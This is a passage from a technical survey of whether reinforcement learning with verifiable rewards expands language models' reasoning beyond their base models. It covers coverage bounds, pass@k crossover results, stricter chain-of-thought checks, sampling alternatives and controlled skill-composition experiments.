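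Chen and colleagues produced this effect in small models trained to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the graphs, the example path followed one hidden rule for choosing between valid routes, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The models could not learn to tell the two kinds of graph apart. The KL divergence from the data kept falling during fine-tuning, but coverage improved until partway through and then got worse. The extra training fit the common graphs better by covering the rare ones less.

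A model can also have good coverage despite a high loss. The loss on a response tends to grow with the response's length, and a guarantee based on loss alone would require a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the loss. In a second set of graph tasks, the divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to the length of the path, while coverage hardly changed.

### Many samples and few checks

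Best-of-$N$ is a crude way to search. A cleverer algorithm might choose what to try next from what it has already learned, and so need less help from the base model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that it can save on checks but not, in general, on samples. They measure the base model by its coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best policy under the penalty raises the probability of any response:

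$$C = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the earlier example, where 0.001 became 0.96, $C$ is about 960, roughly the number of attempts it takes to see a success by chance.

The lower bound covers any algorithm that can use the model only by sampling from it. Unless the algorithm checks a fixed fraction of all possible responses, the number of samples it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to $C$, up to a limit set by $\beta$ and the number of adjustable parameters. The proof uses a case where a single rewarding response is hidden among a huge number of others. The algorithm can either search blindly through the parameter settings or keep sampling from the base model until the response appears, and both take a lot of computation.

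The number of checks need not grow with $C$. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many responses but checks a response only when it differs enough from those already checked. This would help when each check requires a laboratory experiment or an expert's opinion. In RLVR, the check is often a short program and generating attempts takes most of the computation, so reducing the number of checks matters less.

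These results assume a simple kind of model, in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features and some setting of that layer gives the best policy. Real training changes the whole network, including the features. The lower bound shows that no algorithm of this kind can always avoid the effects of poor coverage, but some real tasks may be easier than finding one hidden response.

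### Familiar steps and unreachable solutions

Critics of RLVR sometimes say that it only brings out what was already in the base model. The phrase is ambiguous when a solution has many steps. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability

$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$$

If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the probability becomes

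$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Before training, the model could already take each step of the solution. It gave the full solution a probability above zero, but one too low for anyone to sample it. After training, more than one attempt in three produced the full solution. Whether the solution was "already in the base model" therefore depends on what that phrase means. Experiments that count successes over many attempts can test only whether a solution turns up within those attempts.

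Foster and colleagues make the same point about tokens. If the best policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the base model does, it may still make a response of $H$ tokens $2^H$ times as likely. They give a second algorithm that explores from partial responses instead of always starting again, so the computation it needs depends on coverage of single tokens. This algorithm also assumes that a token-by-token model of the same simple kind can represent the best policy.

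An outcome reward on the twenty-step problem could not have produced this improvement by itself, because no attempt would ever have earned it. Rewarding success on shorter problems that use the same steps could have produced it. At the start, 1% of attempts at a two-step problem succeed, and about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Once each step is right 80% of the time, about 1.2% of attempts at the twenty-step problem succeed and 17% of groups contain a success, so training can switch to the full problem.

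The calculation leaves out lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about one time in a thousand, however many steps a real solution takes. An outcome reward can therefore reinforce wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### Repeated rounds, curricula and transfer

The formula for $\pi^*$ limits how far a policy can move from a fixed reference copy. DeepSeek repeatedly replaced R1-Zero's reference copy, and each replacement lets the odds of success grow by another factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, five ideal rounds would raise a probability of $10^{-20}$ to about 0.98, so the limit on one penalized round does not limit a long run. But each ideal round still assumes that training finds the correct responses, and replacing the reference copy does not supply a missing reward signal.

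A curriculum, in which problems get harder as the model improves, does address it. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove how much a curriculum can help on tasks that update a state by the same rule at every step, such as keeping a running total on a clock face. Their algorithm cuts a task of length $T$ into blocks of length $B$, learns to solve the blocks and then chains them together. Errors add up along the chain, so with $L$ blocks the error rate per block must average at most $1/(4L)$ to keep the whole task correct three times in four. The algorithm reaches this accuracy by training several models, each with more weight on the cases earlier ones got wrong, and taking their most common answer.

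The base model then needs good coverage of blocks rather than full-length solutions. If the twenty-step problem were of this kind, the base model would start with a one in a hundred chance of getting a two-step block right, compared with one in $10^{20}$ for the full solution. This improvement requires a checker that can test the state partway through a task, which a stored final answer can't do. The theorem also assumes that each step has one correct result, that the current state contains everything relevant to the next step, and that the base model has a reasonable chance of getting each possible block right.

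A set of problems of mixed difficulty may act as a curriculum even if no one orders them, because the model solves the easier ones first. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theory of why progress under an outcome reward can stay flat for a long time and then jump. It also cites earlier evidence that reinforcement adds new ability mainly when the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do.

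Whether such progress carries over from one problem to another is hardest to capture in a theorem. Mroueh's analysis treats each problem separately, as if the model could change its answer to one without affecting its answers to the others. A real network uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding success on one can raise the success rate on another that has never produced a reward.

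Mroueh's experiment shows some of this transfer. He trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school word problems and tested it on 1,319 new ones, with 50 attempts at each. Average success rose from 21% to 37.5%. He also followed a few test problems individually during training, and those the model had never solved at the start hardly improved. In this small experiment, the gains came mostly on problems the model already had some chance of solving.

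## Comparing models before and after reinforcement over many attempts

Mroueh's small experiment suggested that reinforcement mostly helps on problems a model already had some chance of solving. Researchers have tested this on larger models by giving a base model and its reinforced version hundreds of attempts at the same problems and counting how many each solves at least once. If the base model solves just as many, reinforcement may only have made success more reliable.

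### Pass@k and curves that cross

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem is correct. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, it equals

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

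$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct attempt. With one success in 10 attempts and $k = 5$, half of the groups contain the success, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into the first formula would give 0.41, and that shortcut is too low on average. The group-counting estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average to the true value over many repetitions. It gets noisier as $k$ approaches $n$, and at $k = n$ it is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise.

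Two models can rank differently depending on $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a reinforced model solves 60% of problems every time and the rest never, while its base model solves 80% of the problems with probability 0.02 per attempt and the rest never. With one attempt, they score 60% and 1.6%. With 256 attempts, the reinforced model still scores 60%, but the base model scores about 80%. Their scores are equal at about 69 attempts. The reinforced model is much more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but at least a fifth of the problems can be solved only by the base model.

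### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues released the best-known comparison of this kind in April 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, where it was a runner-up for best paper.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used open models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, with 8 billion. The reinforced versions had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME 2024. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and Minerva (which has many physics questions), and 1,024 on two school contests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also tested programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures, in both cases starting from models that had already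 had some fine-tuning.

The reinforced models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the strongest reinforced models led by nearly 30 points with one attempt, but their base models still overtook them with more attempts.

The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 and its reinforced version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. On a group of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the reinforced model solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

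Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. These are the percentages for their GRPO run:

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
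| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the trained models do about as well as the base model when each gets 256 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement algorithms, and their pass@256 on the new Omni-MATH problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six scored slightly above the base model there, and all six scored above it on MATH500. The loss is clearer after longer training. By step 450, the trained model was 5.2 points below the base model on Omni-MATH, a difference of about 43 problems.

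One test of whether the reinforced model reasoned in a new way measured the perplexity of its responses under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and is lower for more predictable text. On two AIME problems, the reinforced model's responses had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own responses. This is evidence against a wholly new style of reasoning, but two problems are a small sample, and an average over hundreds of tokens can hide a few decisive ones that the base model would rarely choose.

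Distillation, unlike reinforcement, widened the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base model as $k$ grew. But the teacher was a much larger model that had itself learned by reinforcement, so the result doesn't show whether imitating human-written solutions would have the same effect.

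All these models are small compared with the leading commercial systems, and their training was short. The GRPO run's 450 steps come to about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. In their conference talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in models with 72 billion parameters. A preliminary experiment also found it in Magistral Medium, a June 2025 model from the company Mistral that they called near-frontier. The pattern is therefore less likely to be limited to small models, but much larger reinforcement runs remain untested.

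### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also get answers right by luck. Someone guessing the answer to an AIME problem at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries.

To check whether correct answers came from valid reasoning, Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest questions, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 such questions, with at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. The reinforced model had also answered 25, with valid reasoning for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 questions that the base model could sometimes get right without any reasoning. On the rest, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six hard questions, excluding one unclear case, and the reinforced model for four of six.

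These numbers are small, and the checking was not strict enough. One of the two base-model solutions printed as correct answers an AIME question about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then gets 805 instead of 905 for another sum. The two mistakes cancel, so it arrives at the right answer, 73.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The researchers used it to compare Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning, over as many as 1,024 attempts. There were too many solutions to read, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged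 each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the reinforced model stayed clearly ahead at every $k$ on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The gap was small on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found valid solutions. There was no improvement on Minerva, possibly because DAPO's training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers and did not carry over to physics.

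Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, and suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and faulty reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantage of an attempt with correct reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

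where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p_c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, correct reasoning has an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty reasoning −0.36, so training favours correct reasoning even though the checker never looks at it. If some shortcut reaches the right answer more often than sound reasoning does, training favours the shortcut instead.

This argument supports the claim that reinforcement makes correct reasoning more common, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is new. A base model that reasons correctly once in 10,000 attempts would probably fail the stricter test even with 1,024 attempts. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, scores on the stricter test improved within the first 20 steps, which looks more like bringing out an existing ability than slowly discovering one.

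In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the starting models also caught up on programming problems. Guessing is a poor explanation there too, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which found that its reinforced model kept an advantage at up to 1,024 attempts on a newer set of programming problems.

### How training can lose rare solutions

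In the formula for the best policy under a penalty for departing from the original model, reward never lowers the overall probability of a correct answer. If reinforced models really do stop solving some problems that the original models could solve, the cause must be how training works in practice.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the crossing of the curves "pass@k inversion" and traces it to problems that the base model rarely solves. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success to learn from. Updates from easier problems change the same parameters and make the model's responses less varied, so the rare solution can disappear before training has ever rewarded it.

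Zhou tested this with a change to GRPO. Before training on a problem, the frozen base model makes eight attempts at it. If at least one succeeds, training goes ahead as usual. If all eight fail, the method drops the reward for that problem and penalizes the model for moving away from the base model's responses. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test was 73.0% with the change, 68.3% with unmodified GRPO, and 69.1% for the base model. The change also raised pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0%.

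These figures need an independent check. Zhou reports about 201 lost problems in total but 654 among the rarely solved problems alone, even though the total should include those 654. The scores for the base model and one GRPO run also match those reported by Yue and colleagues to the decimal, despite a different training set-up.

Yue and colleagues found mixed evidence for this explanation. When they raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, which makes rare successes easier to catch, pass@128 improved, but that run was also shorter, and shorter training reduces pass@128 less. When they added a small penalty for moving away from the base model on every problem, pass@128 got much worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that staying close to the base model protects rare solutions. They also raised the reinforced model's temperature until its responses were as varied as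 the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems at large $k$, so lost variety explains only part of the gap.

### Longer training, earlier starts and help from a teacher

Another response is that the reinforced models had too little training, or the wrong kind. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) suggested that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. Wen and colleagues say that *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training but also acknowledged a loss on pass@k.

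*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate NVIDIA report, describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours, over eight successive runs, on some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When progress stalled or scores fell, they often replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Pass@1 rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains show that reinforcement can keep improving a small model for a long time. But pass@1 measures success on a single attempt, so the gains don't settle whether the model can solve problems that were out of reach before.

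Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the SFT before reinforcement causes the narrowing. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving copies along the way, and applied reinforcement directly to some copies and after SFT to others. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, although some early runs did not improve. Direct reinforcement also raised pass@32. In the copies given SFT first, SFT raised pass@32 and reinforcement then lowered it slightly.

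Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, so it had little left to discover through reinforcement. But this can't explain Yue and colleagues' mathematics results, because those models had no SFT either. Also, $k = 32$ is too small to rule out a later crossing. In the example at the start of this section, the reinforced model would score 60% at 32 attempts and the base model 38%, so reinforcement would seem to have widened the model's range.

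The results on harder problems fit the theory that reinforcement depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Direct reinforcement worked less well on competition problems. Pretraining on an additional 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning made the gains from reinforcement much larger, but quadrupling the model's size hardly changed them.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the lack of reward on hard problems. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in three rounds. At the start of a round, they had the student model attempt each training problem 256 times and sorted the problems by difficulty. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the student rarely or never solved, and the student learned from these solutions by SFT. Finally,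 they trained the student with ordinary GRPO on problems of a suitable difficulty.

Average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts in 538 cases. The trained model solved the problem in 226 of those cases, but failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded.

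This is the largest gain at high $k$ in these experiments, but reinforcement didn't produce it alone. The teacher's solutions are imitation data, and Cai and colleagues did not test a model that had the solutions without the reinforcement. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. One starting model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, got 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256, yet Wen and colleagues relied on the same model to judge AIME solutions. A tight limit on response length or a problem with answer formats could produce such scores, and training that overcame either problem would look like new ability.

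### Changing how a base model samples

If reinforcement mainly makes good responses more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using the power distribution. This distribution gives each whole response $x$ a probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is its probability under the base model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1, which shifts probability toward responses that were already likely.

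In the power distribution, a step's weight depends on the continuations that follow it, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model begins a solution with step A 40% of the time and always continues in the same way, and begins with step B 60% of the time and then splits evenly between three continuations. The single most likely response starts with A. At $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so A is more likely. At the corresponding low temperature, the weights are $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for A and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ for B, so B is more likely.

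Sampling from this distribution exactly would mean adding up $p(x)^\alpha$ over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it by rewriting. The model drafts a block of text, and the program picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. If the rewriting uses the base model's ordinary probabilities, the program accepts the new version $x'$ in place of the old one $x$ with probability

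$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\}$$

At $\alpha = 4$, it always accepts a more likely version and accepts a version half as likely with probability 1/8. After several rewrites, it moves on to the next block.

With three small open models, this method came close to GRPO on MATH500 and sometimes beat it on programming problems, which the GRPO training did not include. It also did much better than GRPO over many attempts. It uses no reward or answer key, but it takes a lot of extra computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation by rewriting mainly where the model's predictions of what comes next are uncertain.

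Later tests on harder problems were less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) compared the original method with reinforcement on Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH500, the original method raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement reached 84.4%. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the method gave no consistent gain over always taking the most likely token, and with a larger model it did worse. About 22% of its AIME responses ended without an answer, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling, so the limit of 8,192 tokens may have lowered its scores. Like majority voting, the method also fails when the responses the base model favours are wrong, as they often are on hard problems.

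To find the source of the gain from reinforcement, Zhang and colleagues ran the base model and its reinforced version side by side on 120 AIME problems. Where the two models ranked different next tokens as most likely, the researchers used the reinforced model's choice. Otherwise, they used the base model's. The reinforced model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the reinforced model's 19.3%.

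Some of this gain came from the first word. The reinforced model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model start that way raised its accuracy to 13.2%. With the same opening, using the base model's own most probable token wherever the two models differed gave 14.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore depended on which tokens the reinforced model chose at those points.

This helps to explain the earlier finding about perplexity. The base model can assign high probability, on average, to a reinforced model's solution that still depends on a few choices the base model would seldom make. The base model could do nearly all of the work, but it needed the reinforced model to make those few choices.

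### Unsolved problems and human ceilings

A base model may still be able to solve a problem that it fails in 256 attempts. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1.2%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million failures. If training raises the success rate from 0.5% to 2%, the chance of failing all 256 attempts falls from 28% to less than 1%. The problem may then seem newly solvable, although the base model could already solve it. For the twenty-step problem from the theory, though, no feasible number of attempts could tell it apart from an impossible one.

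The limit of the base model's range is also different from a human-level ceiling. A reinforced model could solve problems that its base model never does and still be worse than an average contestant. It could also surpass every human expert while staying within its base model's range, if the base model occasionally wrote a solution that no person had found. These experiments couldn't detect such solutions because they used contest and textbook problems with known answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had gone beyond what people collectively know.

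## Training experiments in which the starting skills are known

Comparisons over many attempts are hard to interpret partly because developers rarely publish their base models' pretraining data. If a reinforced model solves a new kind of problem, it may have learned a new skill, or it may be using a method from its pretraining text more reliably. To tell these apart, researchers have run small experiments in which they control which skills a model has before reinforcement learning begins. Some pretrain models from scratch on text they chose, while others teach an existing model invented skills that no pretraining text could contain.

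### Teaching the parts and withholding the combination

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented a task with 25 functions that change strings of letters. One function deletes adjacent repeats, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another puts brackets around every character. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model could not guess what they did.

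In the first stage, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code for one function at a time and had it work out the function's output for a given string. They kept the correct responses, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. Fine-tuning a model on its own attempts that pass a check is called rejection fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model had to recall what each function did.

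In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for producing the correct final string. The problems identified the functions only by name. One run used single functions, another used pairs such as f(g(x)), and a third used both. The researchers trained on combinations from one group of functions and tested on combinations from another, so the model had already learned each function in a test problem but had never been trained to combine them.

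Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. When training included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had not been trained on any chain longer than two.

Other experiments also suggest that practising skills separately is not enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

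Yuan and colleagues also had another model classify the mistakes on three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the responses ignored the combination altogether, for example by applying only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. Afterwards, no responses ignored the combination, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong. The model had learned to follow the problem's structure but was still far from reliable. A model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time and made no other mistakes would solve about 73% of these problems.

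The ability to combine steps carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player makes a target number from given numbers, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and reinforcement learning that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%, with no reinforcement learning on Countdown itself. A model with the same string training but without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

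However, some arrangements of steps are harder to combine than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models directly on Countdown and found that they could handle more numbers and new shapes of expression. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before long chains, and remained unreliable on chains that nest to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

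Yuan and colleagues gave the models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On chains of five functions, the reinforced model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with the starting model overtaking the reinforced one as attempts increased. On single functions and pairs, the starting model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment largely caught up. The pairs used in training were therefore already within its range, and training could reward its occasional successes on them. Those successes became common, and the improvement extended to longer chains that the starting model almost never solved.

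### Whether imitation could teach the same skill

In the same experiment, several rounds of rejection fine-tuning on pairs of functions improved accuracy on three-function problems by less than one percentage point. The researchers conclude that the model needed both reinforcement learning and practice at combining functions.

Rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both trained the model on its own attempts. Rejection fine-tuning trained it to copy only the successes, while reinforcement learning also made the failures less likely. Neither method used a teacher's worked examples of how to combine functions, so this comparison does not show that imitation in general would fail.

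*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a test that did include supervised examples of combinations. Fine-tuning on these examples produced most of the improvement, bringing accuracy on chains of four string functions to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With reinforcement learning but no such examples, accuracy stayed below 3%, even with twice the token budget.

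The better method may depend on how similar the test is to the training examples. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on combined examples worked better on problems similar to those in training. Teaching the model the separate skills and then using reinforcement learning worked better on a test with no matching training examples, where this method reached 37%.

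In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They knew the rules, so they could check every rewrite. With reinforcement learning, the model first got better at single rewrites. It then began to merge several rewrites into one valid step, and it reused these larger steps on other problems. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved quickly at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts.

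The merged steps are evidence that reinforcement did more than select finished solutions from the base model's usual output. After reinforcement, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, showed a similar effect when trained to simplify logic circuits. In 16 attempts, the reinforced model found valid compressed solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. However, new strategies emerged only if the model had already learned during pretraining to organise simple rewrites into a procedure.

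### Settling on a familiar style

An earlier experiment gave a less favourable picture of what reinforcement learning adds. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and one billion parameters on mathematical text and sets of worked problems. The solutions in TinyGSM were short Python programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 used code in another style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary language. Each set had a recognisable format, so the researchers could see which part of the pretraining data a response resembled.

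They then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets soon wrote almost only in TinyGSM's format, and its largest rise in accuracy coincided with this switch. By the end of training, its score with 64 attempts had fallen slightly. A stronger penalty for moving away from the pretrained model preserved some of the other formats and kept the 64-attempt score stable, and the single-attempt score was similar to the one under the weaker penalty.

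Reinforcement usually favoured the most accurate format, but not always. In one case, the pretrained model used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62% of its responses and TinyGSM's for 28%, and reinforcement moved it to TinyGSM's. When the researchers doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining, the model started from a similar split but settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format. TinyGSM's format was more accurate, and overall accuracy fell. Reinforcement moved the billion-parameter model to ordinary language, which had been its least common format.

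These results show that reinforcement learning can amplify one pattern from pretraining and suppress others, but a change of format is weak evidence that a model has also gained a skill. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a billion-parameter model trained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on the harder MATH500 problems. Its pretraining included similar problems, so it may have been using known methods more reliably. On recent AIME problems, the models improved little or not at all with one attempt per problem, but they improved with 64.

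Choosing between known methods can still produce a large gain. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model an unfamiliar arithmetic with 11 numbers and shuffled labels. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and had to find the result of several operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. It could work through the operations forwards or backwards, and each method suited one kind of problem.

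The researchers taught one copy of the model to work forwards, another to work backwards and a third to do both. All three initially solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. After reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps, the forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% on these problems and the backward-only copy at about 50%, while the copy that knew both methods reached at least 95%. Before this training, that copy chose between the methods at random. Reinforcement learning taught it which to use and made it better at carrying them out, but the researchers saw no new method emerge.

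### Practising just beyond what pretraining covered

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) suggest that these results differ because the problems differ in how hard they are for the starting model. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems that each took two to ten arithmetic operations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. In testing, they counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky answers.

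On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved accuracy with one attempt but not pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. The model could already solve these problems given enough attempts. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were harder, but the pretrained model solved some. Training on these raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, both at that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

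Zhang and colleagues argue that studies disagree about what reinforcement learning adds because their tasks differ in how well pretraining already covers them. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while experiments on unfamiliar synthetic tasks leave more room to improve. The explanation is plausible, but nobody can check exactly what the models in Yue and colleagues' study had seen in pretraining.

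Pretraining also had to include some problems about a subject for reinforcement learning to extend the model's skills to it. The researchers wrote the same kinds of arithmetic problem about different subjects, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. During pretraining, the model saw one of the subjects only in simple two-operation problems. If these made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning did not extend the model's skills to that subject, even though half the reinforcement learning problems were about it. With 1%, the model improved even on problems with 20 operations.

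The researchers also compared reinforcement with mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement. Here, it meant more next-token prediction on solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. With a fixed amount of computation, spending all or 80% of it on imitating these solutions worked best for new problems of the same length. For longer problems, with 15 to 20 operations, spending 80% on reinforcement worked better.

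### When a complete solution never appears

In their film-quotation experiment, Clay and colleagues also tested the importance of coverage by changing how often the same model produced the quotation before reinforcement. Qwen3-1.7B normally produced it about 0.5% of the time, and training with a pass-or-fail reward raised that to only 10%. When fine-tuning first raised the starting rate to 14%, the same reward raised it to 98.7%. Model size cannot explain the difference because it was the same both times.

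The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. A pass-or-fail reward raised its success rate from about 4% to 10%, while a reward that gave partial credit for useful steps raised it to 92%. Some of the new solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution. But neither reward produced a full solution after fine-tuning had lowered the starting rate to zero. These tests show how much the reward and the starting point can matter, but not that the model learned a general skill, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same problem.

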